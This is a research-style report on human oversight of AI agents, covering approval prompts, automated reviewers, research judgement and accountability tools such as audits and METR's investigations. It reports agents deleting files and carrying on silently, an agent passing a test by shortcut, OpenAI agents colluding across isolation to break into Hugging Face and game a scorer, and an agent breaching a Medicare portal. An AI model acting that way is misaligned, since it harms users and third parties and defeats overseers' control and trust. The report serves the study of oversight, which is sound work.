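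The raters could often see the right answer. On questions about deceptive models, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. Splitting the question into parts left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the change. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias by over 30 points, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. The assistant had no web search for those factual questions, although the model used for comparison did.

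Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to tell whether to believe the raters or the model. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing raters with a model. Even when they chose between the two using the rule that did best on the test questions in each case, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on either the raters or the model alone, whichever was better.

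These findings favour help that gives people evidence without telling them what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. Asking raters for their own judgement before they see any advice might also protect their independence, and researchers could test this easily.

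### Judging research

AI safety research is a hard case for assisted judgement, because developers may want to hand much of it to AI and then have to decide whether the results are sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested an early part of this work, choosing between research proposals. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the raters were confident and the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

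The best model tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. They based this estimate on scores from other researchers, often a different one for each proposal. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

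Neither figure measures how well people judge research in general. Agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering, so the test consists of the cases on which researchers agree most. No one carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

AI does far better where it can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

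In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about AI agents taking over the parts of alignment research that nobody can measure. They call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning work that has no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge in the same direction. One example is deciding what an honesty test shows about a model's behaviour outside the test. They argue that if training rewards research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss, even if the agents don't sabotage anything.

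Reviewers may also not be used to looking for some of those errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

Even studies that are individually sound can mislead as a group. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, that chance may be close to 20%. Studies produced by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who reads them one by one may never notice.

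Human scientists also make errors that their colleagues miss, sometimes for decades, but later experiments usually expose these errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on such correction, because an error may come to light only when a dangerous model is released. The argument is strongest for a single decision with irreversible results. Many smaller mistakes would show up in ordinary use, and developers could learn from them.

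Debate and similar methods would help by breaking a large judgement into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts will still disagree about some of the smaller judgements, and that existing methods have no good way to combine judgements whose errors are correlated. They think breaking up the task is still worthwhile if people judge the parts better than the whole, but it is not yet known whether people do so in safety research.

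### When no expert can mark the answers

The experiments with non-experts can show that a kind of AI assistance fails, and sometimes why. A failure that comes from people's habits, such as missing a model's mistakes after seeing its answer, will probably recur with stronger systems. A success may not recur, because the non-experts lack only knowledge that other people have and can explain, while a superhuman system may use ideas that no person has worked out yet.

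On a superhuman task, there is also no expert to tell the overseers whether their method has worked. They have to decide for themselves when to trust it, so their confidence needs to predict whether they are right. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Confidence can therefore help overseers decide which verdicts to check again, but a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong.

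The assistant may share the errors of the model it is meant to check, especially if it is a copy of that model. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%). In panels that mixed different models, they gave up correct answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%). The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. Using an assistant from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but it will not remove errors that most models share.

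An assistant that steers the overseer toward a particular verdict is a worse problem. In 72 conversations in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. A model that lied skilfully would contradict itself less readily. Researchers can instruct today's models to mislead people, as they already do with one of the two sides in debate, but future models may be more persuasive.

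Answers can sometimes be checked without an expert. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research questions that scientists settled after the model's training data ends. The model and its non-expert overseers would reach a conclusion without knowing the published result, which would then show whether they were right. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Both tests can become harder as models improve, but the first works only for questions that people have answered, and the second only for errors that a person or an AI system has planted.

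## Human judgement as runtime control

A person who controls a running agent has to notice that an action needs attention, understand what it will do, decide whether to allow it, and act before it takes effect. Failing at any step lets the harm through. Alexey Grigorev, for example, noticed the command that deleted his site's database but did not understand what it would destroy. An overseer who manages each step 80% of the time stops only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of harmful actions.

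Human factors researchers studied these steps in factories and cockpits decades before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about automated industrial plants, sets out many of the problems. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes dealing with the automation's own failures. Bainbridge therefore argued that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

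### Noticing

People are bad at watching for things that seldom happen. In laboratory studies that began in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed this decline, according to Klein and Feltmate's review *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Urging them to pay attention had no effect.

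*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or stop looking. An employer could counter reluctance by rewarding people who raise doubtful cases, but that would not help someone who is daydreaming.

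Bainbridge concluded that nobody can do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Rarity causes misses even in short tasks. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of cases or fewer. Training does not remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.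 Searchers may get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and answer too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Approval prompts can also have this problem, even though each action waits for a person's decision. If nearly every prompt is harmless, the person is again looking for a rare target. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test so far. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, an AI model that checks each proposed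 action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. The published totals imply this split:

| | Reviewer stopped it | Reviewer let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Unlike the raters in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, the testers would have added almost nothing to the reviewer. They stopped 15% of the commands the reviewer stopped but only 5% of those it missed, so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

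The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells the product that this result favours. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own projects may do better. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch fewer disguised ones. The reviewer's 89% was also measured on these commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted.

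In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they review them, because most commands are safe and a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they read the plans. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because people often reject a plan when they would do the job differently.

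Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, an AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users were not randomly assigned to manual approval or automated review, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

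People's own accounts are only slightly more favourable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

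Boredom may be a bigger problem for overseers over months than over minutes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week between statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they remained unsure whether their comments had any effect. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it does not show whether losing interest made them worse at catching mistakes.

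### Understanding

An overseer who notices a request still has to work out what it means. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up a set of predictions and partly made decisions that the instruments don't show. A person who has only been watching an automated plant lacks this picture, and has very little information to act on if they must take over quickly.

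Skills also fade. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would lack. Most programmers who now approve an agent's commands learned to write such commands themselves, but their successors may never do so.

Bainbridge also saw a difficulty that practice would not remove. A computer that follows fully specified rules can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules correctly. A person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, there is no reason to trust that judgement about what is acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her argument, made about industrial control forty years ago, is close to the non-transfer argument.

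Approval prompts from today's coding agents often leave out what the overseer needs to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The prompts show the command but not its effects on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it permits whatever the script contains. An uninformative prompt was part of the cause in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking.

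Showing overseers everything does not help much. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study published by the research organisation Data & Society, cites a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An overseer reading 250 words a minute would need about half an hour to read them.

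Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test whether agents can do ordinary research tasks properly. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

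They also had quicker checks. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so on a graph one leg's line should rise as the other's falls. If the lines rise and fall together, a biologist can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong. But a biologist would not see every fault this way. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the lines will still alternate. This kind of check is limited by how well the overseer knows the subject, in this case how flies walk.

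### Deciding

People may approve unnecessary actions even when they understand the request. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Every request described the action in plain language.

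One group of participants approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unneeded actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about an unneeded action | Time spent |
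|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves each action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Model passes on some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unneeded actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with approval of each action. The 14.5-point gap between the standing rules and the model's group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Of the standing rules, 81% were "ask", which postpones the decision, so people could still have to decide in a hurry. Participants had approved by hand 133 of the 148 unneeded actions that went ahead in this group.

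The breadth of the categories was part of the problem. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user wanted. Breadth does not explain the rules on private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Two-thirds of participants still chose "ask" there, though they could not know what would happen that day.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and a person may welcome travel insurance they forgot to request. But participants also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take. Yan can't explain why the people with rules approved a larger share of the actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an overseer's sense of control is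 poor evidence that the oversight works.

The model in the second group had referred all seven unneeded actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. When an automated check refers uncertain cases to a person, the protection can only be as good as that person's decisions.

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners decide by rules of thumb. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two-thirds do so when a request is unexpected. Time pressure can override these rules. One programmer who had three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue. If so, training an agent on those approvals would teach it what people approve when they are tired.

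A refusal can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. He may have meant "don't run this command" or "don't attempt this at all", and the button didn't let him specify which.

### Acting in time

How much a person can do depends on how fast things go wrong. Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants follows from this:

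- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If failure takes somewhat less time than that, well-practised responses can buy time, but the operator needs frequent training on a realistic simulator.
- If failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If no reliable automatic response exists and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

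An approval gate makes the system wait for a person's decision, so the person doesn't have to step in before it acts, as they would with a veto. But waiting slows the system down, and one practitioner complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Bainbridge similarly noted that if people are to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a human pace and by methods people understand, even when that is technically less efficient.

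Automation can also reduce the time people have to intervene by hiding the early signs of a fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a fault holds the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Coding agents often fail without making it obvious. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

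Making an agent's actions reversible gives people more time to judge them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews the remaining changes at the end. The agent corrected itself in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still find and reject the damage during the review. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

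Of the reported harms whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 40% were permanent. Holding back an agent's changes would have saved many of the lost files, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of a password. Their file system therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### The arithmetic of attention

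Suppose that a company's agents produce 10,000 permission prompts in a month, that ten of them are dangerous, and that an overseer spends 12 seconds on each. Reading them takes

10,000 × 12 seconds = 120,000 seconds ≈ 33 hours

If the overseer catches dangerous commands at the rate of Anthropic's testers, the number stopped is

10 × 13.6% ≈ 1.4

So in 33 hours of work, the overseer stops one or two dangerous commands and lets eight or nine through. At the 5% rate that testers reached after 50 prompts, the overseer would stop one dangerous command every two months. The estimate of 12 seconds per prompt may be too high. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds on each of their 18 prompts, which would reduce the total to 22 hours.

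Now put an automated reviewer first. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands given to the testers and, in an earlier version, 0.4% of harmless actions. These figures come from different tests, so the result is only rough:

| | Number | Blocked by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 8.9 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 40 |

A person can spend five minutes on each of the 49 blocked actions and finish in about four hours. Nearly one in five of these actions is dangerous, instead of one in a thousand, so the person is no longer searching for a rare target. About one dangerous command gets past the automated reviewer, and no human sees it.

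The person checking the blocked actions can only release them, because the reviewer has already stopped them. Releasing them is useful for the 40 harmless actions and harmful for the nine dangerous ones. If people released dangerous actions as often as Yan's participants approved the ones that the model had passed to them, four of the nine would go ahead. Yan's examples were much milder, so the real share should be smaller. Still, a company that cares mainly about preventing damage may do better to let the block stand and have the agent look for another way. Claude Code's automatic mode largely works like this, but it returns to asking the user about each action after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

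### Which findings should last

The findings about attention, habit and timing describe people, so there is little reason to expect them to stop holding when agents improve. Overseers will still tire, click through familiar requests and need time to understand the situation. The exact percentages will change with the interface and the stakes, but the decline over a long run of prompts should remain.

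Better agents may make overseers more complacent, as Passi and Singh also warn, but this need not make the agents more dangerous overall. If dangerous commands fall from ten in 10,000 to one, an overseer who stops none of them lets one through, compared with eight or nine for the overseer in the example above. Human oversight then contributes less, but total harm also falls unless the remaining accident is much worse than the old ones.

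Evidence that people can recognise a harmful action is less likely to hold as agents become more capable. Practitioners look harder at deletions and at requests that don't fit the task, which works as long as harm takes those forms. A more capable agent could do damage through a series of ordinary edits that each fit the task. The biologists could tell that a graph was wrong because they know how flies walk, but an agent might one day use a method that no human can check in this way. Here too, evidence of failure is more likely to hold than evidence of success, because people who approve a clearly dangerous command are unlikely to do better with a disguised one.

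The same doubt applies to the automated reviewer. Its 89% figure covers commands that today's model recognises as dangerous, and a stronger agent might find harmful actions that the reviewer does not recognise. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision, but the reviewer can still approve an action whose effects it fails to foresee.

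### What is left for people

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that in April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked a human to approve actions as they came up. They took this as a sign that companies had learned from experience to rely on people. But since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started with an automated reviewer deciding whether to approve actions. If other companies follow, people will approve far fewer individual commands, which raises the question of where their judgement is still useful.

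Plans are one such place, because a plan is short, arrives before any damage is possible, and raises questions that only the user can answer. Wang and colleagues argue that some of what an agent needs to know is missing from its instructions, and that no model, however capable, can supply it. Anthropic's experience supports them. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a set of code changes and has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history. An approved plan that named what the agent may delete would give the reviewer something more definite to check against.

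Approving a plan does not determine how the agent will carry it out. The fruit-fly agent had the right goal but pursued it the wrong way. A user can write the method into the instructions, but the biologists found that brief instructions left the agent to guess, while specifying everything required them to do most of the thinking themselves.

People should also keep control of decisions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending out confidential files. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each approval prompt should show whether the action is reversible and how to recover from it. If there are only a handful of these prompts a week, an overseer can spend several minutes on each and look up what the command will affect.

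Even then, most requests will be harmless, so an organisation may want to plant dangerous ones to keep its overseers alert. The evidence for this is mixed. Across seven experiments on missed rare targets, only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. For the few actions that could do lasting damage, a second person may be the simpler safeguard. Bainbridge warned against making the automation itself fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it.

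Finally, someone needs the authority to stop an agent altogether. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords and other credentials or order its work redone, and that they give those people the time and expertise to do it. A stop button is of little use if an employee must first get a manager's permission to press it. The same people could look after the automated reviewer. As with Bainbridge's alarm, they won't notice just by watching that it has begun to miss things, so they would have to test it regularly with dangerous commands of their own.

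Human overseers will also need practice. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training their operators, because they rarely need a human to step in. Someone who has to stop an agent twice a year will not learn how from doing the job. Simulated incidents can teach overseers to trace what an agent has done and to cut off its access. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so she advised teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems rather than set responses.

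## Human judgement as institutional accountability

When nobody stops a harmful action, people still have to find out how the company let it happen and make the company answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, and need not be the body that gave the actor its power.

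Bovens includes consequences because an actor that cannot face any is only giving out information. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A company that publishes a long safety report is transparent, but it is not yet accountable if no particular person or body can question it about the report.

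Bovens was writing about public bodies in the EU, but his definition also works for AI, with the developer or deployer as the actor rather than the model. Investigators can ask a model why it ran a command, and the answer may be useful evidence. But a model cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, and developers change its behaviour afterwards through training. The forum judges the company's conduct: which tests it ran, what access it gave the agent, what it knew about the danger and whom it told.

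### Five tools

An auditor examines a company whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, if a company says that a person approves every destructive command, an auditor can compare that claim with the agent's logs.

An incident investigation starts from a particular harm and works back to the decisions behind it. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records without an airline's consent. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to withhold information.

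Investigators first have to learn that something happened, so lawmakers require developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the authorities, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the requirement has little effect on a developer that does not look for incidents.

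Liability makes a company pay for harm, usually when the injured party can show that the company was careless. The prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to take care beforehand.

A regulator may be able to restrict a product. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, limit their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

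### Who pays the auditor

Some of the clearest evidence on how to design an audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

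- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was usually less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

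Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and many of these were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new arrangement cut false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

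The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. But it does show that formal rules alone were not enough, because the old system already allowed the regulator to disqualify dishonest auditors and stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

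Checking more often does not always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by much the same team, describes another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of government inspections. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the extra inspections were random and found fewer extreme polluters than inspections the regulator chose. More checking did help in Benjamin Olken's study of Indonesian village road projects, *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), where raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

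An AI regulator could copy the Gujarat design by assigning evaluators to developers, paying them from a common fund and having someone else repeat a sample of their tests. The repeat checks would work well for test scores and logs, but less well for a conclusion such as "the risk is low", which nobody can measure again.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

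These details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though its analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its sender. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An investigator can do this kind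 of check without being as good at hacking as the agents.

But the seven questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on left out some of the most important matters for accountability. METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR writes that it was aware a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR received no fee, so it avoided the financial conflict of interest seen in Gujarat, but it still depends on the companies it investigates for its next invitation.

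By Bovens's definition, the investigation was only part of an accountability process. METR could ask questions and pass judgement, but OpenAI did not have to invite it, and METR could not impose consequences beyond publicity. Its report is most useful as evidence for bodies that can impose further consequences. According to The Decoder, METR has also urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

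### A risk report and its redactions

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

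METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the February risk report and found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited gave little information about the overall level of risk.

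METR based its November view on much better access than outsiders usually get. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

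A third METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had much weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

| Company and month of publication | METR's access | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
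| Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Anthropic, November | Eleven weeks on site, internal data, about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether this affected its findings |

Anthropic made no redactions in October, when METR had seen the least, and many in November, when METR had seen the most. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness. Anthropic may have a good reason to keep the redacted evidence from competitors, but that reason does not apply to a regulator bound to secrecy.

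On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, a filing for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing does not show whether METR's work, new evidence or the legal risk of misleading investors led to the statement. But a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits, whereas METR could only publish its disagreement.

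### From disclosure to legal action

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, no Australian minister or regulator could have questioned the company about the breach, whatever their powers, because the government did not know about it.

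On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on what the company knew. METR mentions OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but METR's investigation did not cover this. A court can order a company to hand over documents about matters that a voluntary investigation left out.

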